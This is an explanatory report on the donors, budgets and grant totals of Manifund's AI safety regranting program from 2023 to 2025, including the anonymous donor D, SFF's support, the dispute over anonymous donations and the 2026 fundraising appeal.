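# Donors and budgets of Manifund's AI safety regranting program, 2023 to 2025

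## How money reaches a regrantor, and what the yearly figures measure

Manifund, a San Francisco charity, runs a yearly regranting program for AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. In regranting, a donor gives a grantmaking budget to an individual, the regrantor, who decides which projects to fund. The program handled about $1.9 million in 2023, a smaller and less certain sum in 2024, and about $2.1 million in 2025.

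The yearly figures measure different things. The 2023 figure is the $2.012 million in grants that Manifund counted in its review of that year, including $95,000 from outside donors rather than regrantors. The 2025 figure is the $2.1 million budget shown on the program's public grant dashboard, Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, which listed $2.0 million of it as granted by July 2026. The 2024 figure is an estimate. Manifund's fundraising post *Regranting in 2026* puts the regranting budget since the start of the program at $5.2 million, and subtracting the other two years leaves roughly $1.2 million. Because that subtraction mixes budgets with grants, the estimate could easily be off by $100,000 or more.

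### From donor to project

Manifund's formal name is Manifold for Charity. The team behind Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money on future events, founded it in 2022 so that users could turn play money into real donations. It has 501(c)(3) status, the US tax category for charities, so American donors can deduct what they give.

A donor first pays money into Manifold for Charity. Manifund allocates money given for general regranting, either to new regrantors or to existing ones with good records. Donors can also split a gift among named regrantors, and large donors can nominate a new regrantor. Donors can't veto the grants that follow because, according to Manifund's *Ways to give*, the extra coordination would be burdensome without making the grants much better.

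Part of the money pays for Manifund's running costs. According to its donation page, Manifund may take up to 5% of a general regranting gift, so a $100,000 gift could leave as little as $95,000 for budgets. In its announcement of the 2025 round, Manifund instead asked large donors to add 5% on top, which would leave the full $100,000 for budgets.

The regrantor then has a budget on Manifund's website. Some regrantors find a person or project and write the proposal themselves, while others fund proposals that applicants have already posted. Either way, the regrantor publishes an explanation. Several regrantors often back the same project. Manifund reports that Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks change during training, got its first $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gave the first $100,000, and the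 other three followed.

Formally, the regrantor recommends a grant and Manifund makes it. The recipient signs an agreement to use the money for charitable purposes, to stay out of political campaigns and, in nearly all cases, not to lobby for legislation. Under Manifold for Charity's *Process for selecting grantees*, staff then check that the grant is legal, benefits the public and fits the charity's mission. According to its program page, Manifund can veto any grant for any reason but expects to defer to regrantors most of the time. It looks more closely at grants to projects that a regrantor advises, and it generally does not let regrantors pay their own salaries.

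A recommendation can also fail because the round has too little money left. In the last weeks of 2023, regrantors offered more than remained in the round, so Manifund turned down two grants it would otherwise have approved.

After approval, the money moves to the recipient's account on Manifund's site, and the recipient withdraws it by bank transfer. When Manifund launched the program in July 2023, it expected most grants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation between regrantor and recipient. By 2025 it could move money from recommendation to bank account in under a week. Granting and paying are still separate events. At the time of its 2023 review, Manifund had taken in $2.22 million across all its programs and users had withdrawn $1.62 million, leaving about $600,000 not yet withdrawn.

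Manifund adopted its regranting model from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX that ran a large regranting trial in 2022 and closed when the exchange collapsed late that year. Manifund's founders already knew regranting as recipients, because an offer from a Future Fund regrantor had started the first investment round of their prediction-market company. Unlike the Future Fund, Manifund lets anyone donate to a regrantor's budget and makes every grant public. Its regrantors were also volunteers, at least in 2023, whereas the Future Fund had paid its regrantors.

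### Raised, allotted and granted

The program's records contain three measures of money. Money raised is what donors have given or promised for a round, which is one year's program with its own regrantors and budgets. Money allotted is the sum of the budgets Manifund has assigned to named regrantors. Money granted, labeled "deployed" on the dashboard, is what those regrantors have directed to projects.

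These figures can differ widely without anyone making a mistake. Suppose, as an invented example, that a donor gives $500,000 for a round. Manifund assigns five regrantors $80,000 each, or $400,000 in total. It keeps $25,000 of the remainder for operations and holds back $75,000 to top up the most active regrantors. By the end of December, the five have granted $350,000. The program's size that year would be $500,000 measured by money raised, $400,000 by money allotted, or $350,000 by money granted.

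Comparing years is misleading if one figure is money raised and the other is money granted. If the second year were identical to the first, comparing the $500,000 raised in the first year with the $350,000 granted in the second would show a 30% fall even though the program had not changed.

The real figures for 2025 also fall at each step, though less steeply, from $2.25 million raised at the time of the announcement to a budget of $2.1 million on the dashboard and $2.0 million granted. They won't always fall in this order, because donors can add money after an announcement and a regrantor who has run out can get a top-up. Some regrants are investments. In 2023, two regrantors' budgets supplied $40,000 for a stake in Lantern Bioworks, a company working on a bacterium meant to prevent cavities. Under the general policy in Manifund's 2026 post *Why self fund your regranting*, proceeds from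 an investment or a repaid loan return to the regrantor's account, so the same dollar could in principle be granted twice and counted both times.

Yearly totals also depend on whether grants are counted by round or by calendar year. The dashboard's 2025 round runs from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, so it includes some grants made in 2026. The round's largest recipient, Forethought, which researches how society might handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors, all of it in February 2026.

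At the 2023 launch, Manifund wrote that the Future Fund's regranting program had distributed about $100 million over its six months, but that figure looks much more like money allotted to regrantors than money they granted. In a public update from the middle of the trial, FTX Future Fund (2022) described more than $100 million as set aside for regrantors, who had so far granted about $31 million. More than half of them had made no grants yet. By September 1, with about a month of the trial left, their total had passed $50 million, according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022). Regrantors could still have granted the rest in that last month.

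### Money at Manifund that is not regranting

On November 28, 2026, Manifund's home page showed $18 million sent to projects since the charity began, of which $5.64 million had gone through regrantors. Using the organization's total as the regranting program's total would therefore overstate the program more than threefold.

The rest comes from several other programs:

- Public crowdfunding, which Manifund also calls its open call. Anyone can post a proposal and anyone can fund it, much as on Kickstarter. About 40 individual donors gave the $95,000 that has to come out of the 2023 grant total.
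- Impact certificates, a kind of venture funding for charity. Investors buy shares in a project early and get paid if the project later wins a prize for what it achieved. These took $45,000 in 2023.
- ACX Grants, a grants round run by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Manifund supplies the website and handles the payments. The round that opened in December 2023 had a pool of at least $300,000.
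- Donations by users of the Manifold prediction market, the charity's original purpose. At the end of 2023 Manifold was capping these at $10,000 a month.

Manifund has also run one-off schemes, such as EA Community Choice, in which it distributed $200,000 by giving people small charity budgets and suggesting that they reward projects they had already benefited from. An anonymous member of the effective altruism (EA) movement, which is concerned with doing the most good per dollar, supplied the money. The $200,000 does not belong in any regranting total, though it is easy to confuse with the 2023 regranting round, whose main backer was also anonymous.

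Crowdfunding is the hardest of these to separate from regranting, because the two share a website and often pay for the same projects. In 2023 the MATS program, which trains new AI safety researchers, raised $190,000 on Manifund from two regrantors and six ordinary donors. In the 2025 round Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and a conference venue, raised $238,000 on the site, including $135,000 from regrantors. The total on a project's page is therefore an upper limit on what regrantors gave it.

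### The records and their limits

Four kinds of record bear on donors and budgets, and no single kind covers both ends of the process.

Statements about donors, mostly in Manifund's own posts, can establish that someone gave or pledged a certain amount for a round, but they seldom link the money to a particular regrantor's budget, and some donors are anonymous. Budget announcements show who held a budget and how large Manifund intended it to be on that date, but not what happened afterwards. For example, Manifund raised Hubinger's budget during the 2023 round.

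The dashboard is the most detailed of the four. It lists the regrantor, project, amount and month of each grant, often with the regrantor's reasons, but not which donor's money paid for it. It covers everything regrantors chose to fund, including some small grants outside AI safety, because Manifund does not restrict them to that field. The 2025 round, for example, includes a few hundred dollars for a campaign against the culling of male chicks and $5,000 for work on organ donation.

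Tax filings are the only records here that Manifund does not write for potential donors. US charities file a yearly return, Form 990. Siviq, a website that republishes the data, lists Manifold for Charity's revenue as $3.04 million in 2023 and $4.22 million in 2024, with $3.12 million paid out in grants in 2024. These figures are an upper limit on what could have passed through the program, but they cover the whole charity, with no separate line for regranting and no donor names. The 2024 revenue includes $114,419 of investment income, and the grants include $100,000 to promote Georgism, a school of thought about taxing land. The $3.12 million is more than two and a half times the estimate for regranting that year.

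Matching individual grants in a filing to the dashboard is also difficult, because young organizations often receive money through an established charity that handles their accounts, and the filing lists that charity as the recipient. Between August and December 2023, regrantors gave about $335,000 to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. Kindora's profile for fundraisers, *Manifold for Charity*, lists a $325,409 grant for Apollo's work under the name of Rethink Priorities, a think tank. Another $19,160 for the same work, also through Rethink Priorities, appears in the 2024 filing because Manifold for Charity uses cash accounting, which records money in the year it moves.

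The same lag may affect a bigger grant. Dan Hendrycks, one of the 2023 regrantors, directed $190,000 to a project on removing hazardous knowledge from AI models. Manifund dates the grant to January 2024, and the payment is in that year's filing. But according to Manifund's review of 2023, Hendrycks used up the rest of his budget for that round in the last weeks of December, quite possibly on this grant. Moving the grant from one year to the other would change the 2024 estimate by about a sixth.

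## Who supplied the money

Two donors paid for almost all of the 2023 round: an anonymous individual whom Manifund calls D, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grantmaking program financed largely by Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. Manifund's announcements and fundraising posts for 2024 and 2025 mention outside donors but don't name them.

Soon after the July 2023 launch, Manifund's co-founder Austin Chen posted on Manifold a breakdown of the roughly $2.4 million that Manifold for Charity had received.

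| Source | Amount | What the donor gave it for |
|---|---|---|
| Donor D | $1.5 million | Regranting |
| FTX Future Fund | $500,000 | Donations by users of the prediction market |
| SFF | About $400,000 | Anything (unrestricted) |

Chen also listed about $10,000 from a wedding.

### Donor D

Manifund was introduced to D in May 2023. D liked how the Future Fund had run its regranting and wanted to spend $1.5 million over the year doing the same with regrantors D chose. Manifund was in a lull then and already had a website, charitable status and a payment system from an earlier round of small forecasting grants. It also hoped that regrantors would later try impact certificates.

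D chose the regrantors with $400,000 budgets and Manifund's team chose those with $50,000, according to Manifund's reply to a reader of the launch post. D chose five people, four of whom are clear from Manifund's review of the year: Evan Hubinger, Dan Hendrycks, Adam Gleave (who runs the research organization FAR AI) and Leopold Aschenbrenner (then at OpenAI). The fifth was very probably Tristan Hume of Anthropic, because he directed $150,000 to the MATS training program, three times the $50,000 budget of a small regrantor.

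Beyond that choice, D seems to have had little involvement. A commenter on the Manifund launch post suggested a chat channel where each regrantor could talk with their donors. Chen guessed that D had neither the time nor the interest, and thought weekly updates on where the money was going might suit D better. One of the regrantors wrote in the same discussion that work on AI safety was "sort of what the donor wanted", and little else about D's aims is public.

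At a midpoint review in September 2023, D judged the grants somewhat better than expected and was open to renewing the program for the next year, "pending other considerations". The only public source for this is Manifund, which was looking for more donors and so had good reason to report a favorable review. Until the last couple of weeks of December, Manifund expected much of the money in the large budgets to go unspent, so D can't have been judging anything close to the full set of grants.

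Manifund praised the judgment of the regrantors D picked, but found that people with such strong credentials were busy and that $400,000 was too little to justify much of their time. Apart from Hubinger, who made nine grants, they tended to be less active than the regrantors Manifund chose itself.

### SFF's general support

After planning the program with D, Manifund decided that five regrantors were too few. It wanted more discussion among them and a wider range of grants, so it added a second group of regrantors with about $50,000 each. It paid for this group from its own budget, and most of that money came from SFF.

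SFF gave the $400,000 to support the organization, and Manifund decided to use it for regranting budgets. Manifold for Charity described the money as unrestricted and as one third of SFF's latest grant "to us". That implies a total grant of about $1.2 million, the rest of which presumably went to the prediction-market company. SFF did not choose the regrantors who held these budgets, whereas D chose all five of the large regrantors.

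Manifund used this freedom to bet on people with little or no record of making grants. It called the approach "hits-based delegating", after hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts many failures to get a few large successes. The pool for these regrantors was also about $400,000. Manifund wrote that this money came "primarily" from SFF, so some may have come from other sources, and some of SFF's unrestricted support may have gone to other expenses, such as salaries.

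Two of the small budgets went to Manifund's own staff, Chen and Rachel Weinberg. An anonymous commenter on the Manifund launch post objected that this looked like favoritism. Chen answered that using their own product had made it better, and Weinberg agreed that it looked bad but thought the decision was right. Another commenter, Elizabeth, argued that the person with standing to object was the anonymous donor. Manifund's staff also wrote in the discussion that they had told "our primary donor" about their own budgets in advance, so the donor knew and went ahead. But the donor's consent only partly answers the objection, because the small budgets came mainly from SFF's money.

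### Was there FTX money in the program?

Manifund had received money from the FTX Future Fund and adopted its regranting model. After FTX collapsed, recipients of the fund's money had to worry that it belonged to the exchange's customers and that the bankruptcy estate might demand it back.

Someone emailed Manifund to ask whether FTX money backed the regranting budgets. Manifold for Charity replied publicly that it intended to pay for regrants with money from D and SFF. It said it had spent about $120,000 of the Future Fund's $500,000 on the prediction-market donations it was meant for, and that the remaining $380,000 or so was "in a bit of limbo". Manifund called the ethical questions "somewhat thorny" and hoped to avoid them by raising money elsewhere, but it did not rule out using the balance for other purposes. It also disclosed a separate $1 million from the Future Fund, structured as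 an investment in the for-profit company Manifold Markets. Alameda, FTX's sister trading firm, received shares in return.

Regrantors granted about $1.9 million in 2023, roughly the amount D and SFF together had supplied, so those two sources could have covered the grants without any FTX money. This doesn't prove that no FTX money was used, since Manifund also had running costs to cover. In its review of 2023, Manifund counted the Future Fund grant among its fundraising successes but did not report what happened to the unspent part.

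### The dispute over anonymous donors

D's anonymity became a public issue in August 2024 through a different program, a $200,000 community round. In *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice* (2024), Austin Chen did not name the round's donor but said it was not FTX.

Patrick Gruban, who worked for an organization that supports the EA movement but was commenting personally, replied that anyone who accepts anonymous money is trusting Manifund to have checked the donor as carefully as they would have themselves. Chen said he could reveal little without identifying the donor, but described them as a committed member of the community whom he deeply respected.

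Two days later, Gruban shared notes on the board minutes and internal documents that Manifund publishes. He found what looked like a past deficit of $42,789, no apparent independent oversight by the board, and no description of how staff vet grantees or donors. He found nothing pointing to major criminal behavior. He noted that the previous year's main donor had also been anonymous, and called the combination of large anonymous donations and weak governance a "yellow flag".

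In one of the notes he quoted, a staff member had written that Manifund was "pretty loose" about accounting and kept "one big pot" of money, with a table of transactions to track it. If the FTX Future Fund's $500,000 was in that pot, only bookkeeping separated it from the regranting money.

Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, disagreed with Gruban, arguing that a donor's wish to stay out of public view should not by itself count as a warning sign. He wrote that he and Manifund both knew who the regranting donor was, and that he could vouch for seeing no red flags.

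A commenter named Jason thought the anonymity of the donor, D, should still concern recipients. Manifund tolerates a lot of risk and gives little weight to appearances, he argued, so a recipient who relies on its judgment can't apply stricter standards. He acknowledged that D was anonymous only in a limited sense, because Manifund knows the name and the tax authority would receive it on a part of Form 990 that the public can't see. He also doubted that groups expecting $5,000 or $10,000 should worry about this.

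The disagreement was mostly resolved after that. Nanda accepted that people deciding whether to take Manifund's money could reasonably treat the donor's anonymity as a mild warning sign, though not as evidence of bad judgment by Manifund. He said he was much less tolerant of risk than Manifund and disagreed with several of its decisions, but had no problem with money from this donor. Gruban said he would be more comfortable with an anonymous gift made through Open Philanthropy, the large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, because it had a history of careful checks. Nanda found that reasonable.

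Nanda's statement is the best public evidence about D that doesn't come from Manifund. But he has ties to the program: he was on the list of regrantors for 2025, and an $8,000 regrant of his started a review of AI safety research in 2024. He also edited his comment to make clear that he meant the regranting donor, who might not be the donor of the $200,000. Chen's assurances that the donor was a longstanding member of the EA community and was not FTX were about the community round, so they can't be assumed to apply to D.

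### The donors of 2024 and 2025

It's not publicly clear whether D renewed. Manifund did not mention D in its announcement of the 2025 round or in its two 2026 fundraising posts. Nanda's comment doesn't settle it either, because he was answering a remark about the main donor of 2023.

For 2024 there are two weak pieces of evidence. Gruban, reading the board notes that August, thought that SFF had made the only grant to Manifund in the previous year. This is a tentative, second-hand reading, and he may have been counting only institutional grants, leaving out individuals such as D. Even if he was right, the grant was not necessarily for regranting. Manifund also wrote in a 2026 post that the program of the past three years had let "external donors who are less enmeshed in AI safety" delegate budgets to experts. That sounds more like private individuals than a specialist foundation, but it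 is a general description in a recruiting post, and I wouldn't put much weight on it.

For 2025, Manifund announced that it had raised $2.25 million "so far" and named ten regrantors but no donors. In a draft of the announcement, Manifund wrote that the money came "from donors to distribute to these regrantors", so there was more than one donor. In the published version, Manifund told regrantors to look for opportunities within their own networks, because its donors were not keen to pay for work that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have funded. This suggests that Open Philanthropy was not the main donor that year.

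### Small donors and failed pitches

Manifund had hoped that ordinary donors would add to regrantors' budgets once they saw good grants. A week after the launch, Austin Chen (2023) reported in *what we're funding (week 1)* that the program had seven new grassroots donors and fifteen applications from would-be regrantors. He was already thinking about raising more money to give those applicants budgets.

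According to Manifund, individual donors gave mostly to specific projects in 2023, and very little of their money went to regrantors' budgets. The largest single gift to a project was $25,000 from Dylan Mavrides to Joseph Bloom, an independent AI safety researcher whom a regrantor was also funding. Manifund's list of its ten biggest individual donors adds up to $100,740, more than the $95,000 that all forty or so individual donors reportedly gave that year. The list may include money that donors put into impact certificates or had not yet assigned to a project.

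Chen wanted to raise about $10 million from large donors by the end of 2023, and he offered rewards on Manifold in the site's play money: 200 units for suggesting a donor he hadn't thought of and then contacted, 500 for an introduction, and 2,000 for anyone who ended up giving a significant amount. He already had in mind funders including Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. A copy of the page from about a year later shows that he had awarded only 200 of the 10,000 units, for one suggestion.

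Manifund made its biggest request to Open Philanthropy, asking for $5 million in unrestricted funding in its *OpenPhil Grant Application*. The money was partly to give budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to people on its waiting list and to increase the budgets of regrantors who had done well. By then, Manifund had committed about $0.8 million of its $2.4 million. Open Philanthropy turned the request down, as did Lightspeed Grants, another new grant program, which Manifund had approached specifically about regranting. Manifund also unsuccessfully pitched impact certificates to the startup investor Y Combinator.

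At the end of 2023, Manifund said that the main constraint on the program was raising money for its regrantors. It couldn't afford to give budgets to some good applicants. It had also meant to look beyond the usual EA donors to people such as technology founders and financial traders, but admitted that it hadn't seriously tried.

### The 5% contribution

Manifund takes 5% of donations toward its running costs instead of raising that money separately. Manifund explains on its donation page that this puts a price on its work. If donors don't think the website, vetting and payments are worth 5%, Manifund would rather find out and stop.

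In 2025 Manifund asked only large donors for the extra 5%, and offered in exchange to work closely with each of them on their goals. In its 2026 appeal, it asks donors in general to contribute 5%. If every donor paid this on top of the $2.25 million, it would come to $112,500. Manifund did not state whether the $2.25 million already included the 5%, though the draft's phrase "to distribute" suggests that it didn't.

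### Regrantors who fund themselves

For 2026, Manifund is also seeking money from its regrantors. Many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies, and Manifund says they had taste but no ready money "until now". It is asking such employees to fund part of their own regranting budgets, while Manifund provides the charitable status and handles the payments. It tested this with a program of very small grants run by Leo Gao, an AI safety researcher.

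Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* explains that people with careers like these may have earned enough that Manifund doesn't need to give them more money. It lists Nanda and Hubinger among the lab employees Manifund would like as regrantors.

Under a second offer, anyone with at least $50,000 to donate in 2026 can join as a fully self-funded regrantor. Manifund says the advantage is that many good grants go to individuals, young organizations or companies, which most donor-advised funds (charitable accounts that hold a donor's money until the donor recommends a grant) can't easily pay. As an example, it cites Jueyan Zhang of the AI safety fund AISTOF, who arranged two investments and a loan worth $1.15 million in total. Self-funded regrantors give their own money, so their contributions would raise the program's totals even though no outside donor had given them a budget.

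## Budgets announced for each year

Manifund has published individual budgets for 2025 and two budget tiers for 2023. Little is public about the 2024 budgets beyond a plan. The last row of the table shows what Manifund hopes to raise for a 2026 round.

| Round | Money raised or planned | Regrantors | Individual budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $2 million available (July 2023) | 14 (July 2023); 16 (year-end review) | $50,000 to $400,000 (July 2023) |
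| 2024 | $1.5 million planned (early 2024) | 13, according to an aggregator (undated) | Unknown |
| 2025 | $2.25 million raised "so far" (spring 2025) | 10 (spring 2025); 13 (January 2026) | $100,000 or more (spring 2025); $100,000 to $350,000 (January 2026) |
| 2026 | $2 million minimum, $5 million target (mid-2026) | 10 to 15 at the minimum, 35 at the target (mid-2026) | $100,000 at the minimum, $50,000 or $200,000 at the target (mid-2026) |

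### 2023: two tiers

When Manifund launched the program in July 2023, it had about $2 million to distribute and named 14 regrantors, with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. The regrantors had received their budgets a few weeks earlier. The round was to end after six months, or sooner if the money ran out. Manifund mainly wanted proposals on AI safety, AI governance, forecasting, biological risks and the EA movement, and thought the program would suit people and organizations looking for $1,000 to $200,000.

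In its review of the year, Manifund described a $1.4 million pool for the five large regrantors and a $400,000 pool for eleven small ones. Together they total $1.8 million, somewhat less than the launch figure. The large pool is $100,000 smaller than donor D's pledge. Manifund did not explain this $100,000 difference, though a 5% fee would account for $75,000 of it.

The 2023 budgets, five of $400,000 and eleven of $50,000, add up to about $2.55 million, which is $750,000 more than the pools held. Manifund set the budgets this high deliberately, at least for the small regrantors, because it expected some of them to be inactive or withdraw. The risk was that too many people would use their full budgets, and in December the large regrantors' late grants did push the round over its limit. Each budget is therefore best read as the most one person could grant, and the total is not a good measure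 of the round's size.

Manifund added Renan Araujo and Joel Becker as regrantors in the first week of the round. Araujo helped start new projects at the think tank Rethink Priorities, and Becker was then the most profitable forecaster on Manifold. Manifund chose Araujo partly for his contacts in Southeast Asia, India and South America. Readers of the launch post had complained that few regrantors came from outside the United States, and Chen agreed that the first group was "extremely US/Bay Area-centric". Manifund put other candidates, including specialists in European AI policy and in campaigning for a moratorium on AI development, on a waiting list until it could raise money for them.

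Ryan Kidd, who helps run the MATS training program, and the forecaster Nuño Sempere joined later. Qualy the Lightbulb, a pseudonymous regrantor, withdrew for personal reasons. The 14 regrantors at launch and four additions would make 18, but Manifund counted 16 in its review, so at least one person besides Qualy seems to have dropped out.

The first budget increases came within a month of the launch. In Manifund's summer 2023 newsletter *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, Chen announced $50,000 more each for Marcus Abramovitch and Evan Hubinger. Both had started good grants, contacted promising people themselves and reviewed applications from the open call. The increase roughly doubled the budget of Abramovitch, a small regrantor who ran a cryptocurrency fund, and raised Hubinger's by about an eighth. The $100,000 would have paid for two new small regrantors from the waiting list, so Manifund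 was already choosing to give more to people who had done well rather than try new ones.

### The $50,000 budgets for staff

The anonymous commenter who objected to budgets for Chen and Weinberg was mainly concerned about Weinberg, who was young, had no record as a grantmaker and was married to Chen. Weinberg agreed that nobody would have hired her as a grantmaker in another setting. She had at first told Chen she didn't want the budget.

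Weinberg, who wrote almost all of the website's code, said that a few weeks as a regrantor had led her to improve the questions regrantors answer when they explain a grant, how the site displays projects that need more money, and how applicants set funding targets. She added that the $50,000 would otherwise have sat in a bank account. Chen also pointed out that staff normally make the grants at EA grantmaking organizations. That comparison is weaker, since those organizations usually hire people for their judgment about grants, and Manifund had hired Weinberg to build software.

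Several commenters agreed that testing was needed but objected to the amount. One suggested that $10,000 would work about as well, with each grant a fifth of the size. Chen replied that $10,000 covers only one or two months of someone's salary, or about one regrant. But in the weeks after the launch, he made three much smaller grants himself, which totaled $3,500 and would have fit within a $10,000 budget. He gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, then a game meant to help people interpret AI models, and $500 each to a solar power app and a project on robotic limbs.

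The commenter also suggested testing the site with imaginary money, which they thought should appeal to the makers of a play-money prediction market. A grantmaker replied that people behave differently when no real grant is on offer, since an applicant who takes a call about imaginary money is doing the caller a favor. This is a good reason for staff to have had some real money, but it doesn't show that they needed $50,000 each. Weinberg would probably have found most of the website's problems by making a few small grants.

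### 2024: a plan and a few names

There is little evidence on the 2024 budgets. In a funding application from early 2024, Manifund put its first round at $1.9 million and said it would launch a second in April for $1.5 million, mainly for regrantors with expertise in AI safety. This group would be narrower than in 2023, when one of the small regrantors, Gavriel Kleinwaks, specialized in biosecurity. Manifund hoped to run separate rounds for other causes later in 2024.

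D had pledged the same amount, $1.5 million, for 2023 and may have renewed the pledge, but Manifund did not name a donor in the application. It asked for $500,000 for staff and larger experiments, and hoped to move between $10 million and $100 million to projects in 2024 across all its programs. Manifund also asked readers to treat its plans as a rough sketch, so the $1.5 million is what it intended shortly before the round, and regrantors may have received more or less.

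Manifund counts 2024 as a separate round. Its regranting page has tabs for 2023, 2024 and 2025, but the March 2026 copy stored in Longterm Wiki's *Manifund Regranting Program* shows the 2025 list, not the 2024 one. A copy from March 2025, just before the 2025 round, contains comments by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Adam Gleave on grants they had made, but its text has no budgets. No archived version with the 2024 budgets has turned up.

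One aggregator gives 13 regrantors and about $1.55 million for 2024. There is no list to check this against, so it's unclear whether the figure is the sum of actual budgets or just reflects the plan. It is also hard to reconcile with the estimate of roughly $1.2 million for that year, which counts the 2025 round at its later budget of $2.1 million. If 2025 instead counts at $1.75 million, the sum of the budgets listed in January 2026, the three rounds ($1.9 million, $1.55 million and $1.75 million) add up to exactly Manifund's overall total of $5.2 million. Manifund may have calculated its total this way, but the figures are so rounded that the match could easily be a coincidence.

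The evidence is better for a few individual regrantors. Becker has taken part every year, according to Manifund's 2026 list of people it would like as regrantors. Kidd added to Nanda's regrant for the 2024 review of AI safety research, bringing their total to $9,000, according to Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, a set of assessments by a Manifund employee.

An undated version of Manifund's people page also starts with 15 of the 2023 regrantors, followed by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, and Nanda. The page describes Aschenbrenner as an investor, so it dates from after he left OpenAI in 2024. The new regrantors of 2025 are not at the top of the page. These 17 people could be close to the 2024 group, but the aggregator lists 13, and some of the 17 may be there only because they had been regrantors before.

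### 2025: from ten regrantors to thirteen

In its spring 2025 announcement, Manifund gave each of the first ten regrantors at least $100,000, twice the usual small budget of 2023. Ten minimum budgets would have used $1 million of the $2.25 million raised by then, leaving $1.25 million for larger budgets and more regrantors. Manifund was still taking applications.

Manifund wanted regrantors with good judgment about projects and the time to look for them, ideally at least five hours a month. It suggested early grants of $5,000 to $50,000, so someone with $100,000 could make two to twenty. It also looked for people in different cities, research areas and organizations. Several of the ten, including Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, had previously received Manifund regrants for their own organizations.

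By January 2026 Manifund's regranting page listed 13 people:

- $350,000: Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind
- $200,000: Joel Becker of METR, which measures what AI systems can do
- $150,000: Gavin Leech of the research firm Arb
- $125,000 each: Richard Ngo, an independent researcher, and Ethan Perez of Anthropic
- $100,000 each: Marcus Abramovitch, Alexandra Bates, Tamay Besiroglu, Marius Hobbhahn, Ryan Kidd, Thomas Larsen, Lauren Mangla and Lisa Thiergart

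The first five budgets total $950,000 and the other eight total $800,000, for a combined $1.75 million. Nanda held a fifth of that, but the budgets varied less than at the 2023 launch. The largest was three and a half times the smallest, down from eight times.

Perez, Bates, Abramovitch and Kidd had joined since the announcement. Abramovitch and Kidd had been regrantors in 2023. That year, Aschenbrenner gave $400,000 for computing power and other costs of research projects that Perez was supervising. Bates works at Constellation, an AI safety research center.

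Aidan O'Gara, one of the original ten, was not on the January list. He was an unusual choice because Manifund mostly avoids inviting people who have other money to give, and he already made grants at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Manifund explained that Longview rarely considered grants under $200,000, so a regranting budget would let O'Gara make smaller and riskier ones. No grant from him appears in Manifund's index of the 2025 round, so he probably left before using a budget, though Manifund has not publicly explained why.

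Chen made grants during the round but is not on the January list either, so the $1.75 million doesn't cover every regrantor.

The listed budgets also add up to $500,000 less than the money raised. Some of the difference may have gone to Manifund's running costs, and some was probably held in reserve for budget increases. Bates's budget, for example, was $125,000 by March 20, 2026, according to the copy stored by Longterm Wiki.

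### The 2026 appeal and its outcome

In mid-2026 Manifund asked for at least $2 million for another round, with a target of $5 million. With $2 million, it would give 10 to 15 regrantors $100,000 each to start and use the rest to top up those making good grants. With $5 million, it would start 15 proven regrantors on $200,000 each and another 20 on $50,000 each. Those budgets total $4 million, leaving $1 million unassigned.

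In a follow-up post, Manifund suggested a different way to use the $2 million. It listed about 35 people it wanted as regrantors and said it would love to give each of them $50,000, about $1.75 million in total. Many had said yes, but Manifund didn't yet know whether many others were interested. The list included Weinberg, this time with a note that she was married to Chen. Manifund was also more open to professional grantmakers than in 2025, and invited staff from Coefficient Giving and Longview to take part.

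The first version would repeat 2025 with a similar number of people. The second would be closer to the small tier of 2023, with many people each receiving only enough for a few grants. Manifund also wanted employees of AI companies to pay part of their own budgets, so $2 million from outside donors might have funded more or larger budgets than these sums suggest.

As of late November 2026, there was no public sign that Manifund had raised the money. Manifund's entry for itself in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on November 1, mentions no new regranting round. On November 25, Manifund's people page still listed the 13 regrantors of 2025 first. A donor could have pledged money privately, and Manifund could still announce a round before the end of the year, but the last grants listed in the 2025 round date from June, about five months earlier.

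Manifund received plenty of donations overall, reporting $7.05 million donated through the site in 2026 by November 1, for about 167 projects. Much of that probably came from AISTOF, a separate AI safety fund whose Manifund account shows $2.77 million in grants over the same period. Abramovitch also leads the Falcon Fund, a $500,000 program on the site that began in April 2026. It resembles one large regranting budget, but it has its own call for proposals, and most of its grants are between $25,000 and $150,000.

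Donors interested in regranting also had larger programs to choose from by then. Lightcone Commons, a grant program announced in July 2026, expected to give away about $45 million in its first round. It gives some invited people budgets for grants they can make immediately on their own. SFF has about 40 people who can each approve fast grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, which is more than any regrantor had on Manifund's January 2026 list.

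## What was granted, and how far it matches the budgets

By July 2026, regrantors had granted $5.1 million of the $5.2 million budgeted since the program began.

### What the dashboard counts

In July 2026, Manifund's dashboard showed 331 grants to 201 projects, averaging about $15,000 per grant. Each payment counts as a separate grant. For example, Joel Becker made four payments totaling $72,000 to AI Digest, which makes interactive explainers about AI, and these count as four grants.

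The 146 grants listed for the 2025 round, which ended in June 2026, add up to $1.98 million. Three quarters of them were for about $10,000 or less. Regrantors granted $1.14 million of this in 2025 and $840,000 in the first half of 2026. So when Manifund wrote in its 2026 appeal that 13 regrantors "gave away $2m" in 2025, it must have meant the 2025 round, not the calendar year.

That leaves $3.1 million in 185 grants for the first two rounds. The dashboard has a separate view for each year, but no archived copy of the 2023 or 2024 view has been found.

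The dashboard also shows a total of 22 regrantors, which is low for three rounds, probably because it counts only people who made grants. Fourteen people made grants in the 2025 round, and eight others are known to have made grants in 2023, which adds up to 22. If that is right, everyone who made grants in 2024 also did so in 2023 or 2025.

### 2023 and the December rush

Excluding the $95,000 from outside donors, the grants in Manifund's review of 2023 total $1.917 million, which fits the $1.9 million in Manifund's later funding application. Regrantors also put about $5,000 into impact certificates.

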